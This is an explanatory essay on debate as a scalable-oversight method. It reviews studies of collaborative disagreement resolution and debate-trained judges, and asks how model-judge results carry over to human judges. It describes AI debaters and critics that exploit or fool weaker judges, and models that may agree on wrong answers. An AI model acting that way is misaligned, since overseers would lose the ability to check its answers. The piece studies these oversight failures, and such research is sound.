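Some researchers think the contest itself is the problem, because it rewards persuasion. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose that two models work together to find the source of their disagreement:

1. Each model answers the question and explains its reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
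3. Each model reconsiders and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat this for up to five turns, or until they agree.
5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions where two models disagreed and exactly one was right. Weak judges chose the right answer 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which neither model could concede. Judges who read separate arguments from both models got 57.0%, so the debate that barred concessions was worse than no exchange.

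The judge had little to do with the improvement. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method is therefore closer to letting two models decide than to helping a weak judge check them. On these questions, the better model of each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so always following that model would have worked slightly better than the method. With stronger judges, the method lost its advantage and did slightly worse than debate.

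Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and trying to find the truth, and they don't test their method in training. They warn that the models may agree on a wrong answer. Rewarding agreement would make this more likely, whereas debate's zero-sum rewards are meant to prevent it. Joint narrowing may be useful with models that people already trust, but it can't replace debate as a way of making models trustworthy.

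### Training the judge as well

Another possible defence is to train a better judge, which *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) did using debates. Two copies of a strong model argued for opposite answers. Small models read the debates and learned to judge the answers, with the correct verdicts as feedback. Four small models then labelled new questions, and the strong model trained on those labels.

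On science questions, the strong model got 92.6% right, compared with 91.5% when an ordinary small model supplied the labels and 93.4% when it trained on correct labels. The strong model wasn't rewarded for pleasing the small models, so the experiment didn't test whether they could withstand a model trying to fool them. Training the judges also required questions with known answers.

### What model judges can tell us about people

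Experiments with model judges can show what a debate's incentives lead to over thousands of verdicts. They have shown that the critic may exploit the judge before the solver does, which theories that assume a reliable judge don't predict. Developers could use such experiments to find faulty debate rules before involving people.

The numbers are a much weaker guide to how debate would work with a human judge. A 150-word limit that suits Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite might be too short for a person who needs a technical term explained, or too long for one who is tired. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, so the gap between them may be quite unlike the gap between a person and a much more capable model. People also make different mistakes than models do, so the same trick may not work on both.

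The condition about critics probably carries over in part. If a model is much more capable than the person judging it, a copy of that model will often be better than the person at spotting errors. It is less certain that the person will check the criticism. In the British study with 106 participants, people grew more confident in a model's wrong answers even after researching them. They could trust a confident critic just as much.

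If developers use models as judges, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect, these experiments more directly test the setup developers would use. People would then rely less on judging each debate themselves and more on their ability to audit the process. Someone would have to notice if the judge started to reward bad answers, on tasks where nobody has the right answers for comparison. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model to check the results in experiments on such tasks, but developers won't have a stronger model when they train their most capable one.

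Researchers could test whether tricks learned against a model judge also work on people by showing people debates from different stages of training. In OpenAI's study of prover-verifier games, contractors similarly judged solutions from successive rounds. If people became less accurate as the debaters improved, that would suggest the tricks work on people too. Kenton and colleagues didn't include human judges, so their experiment doesn't answer this question.
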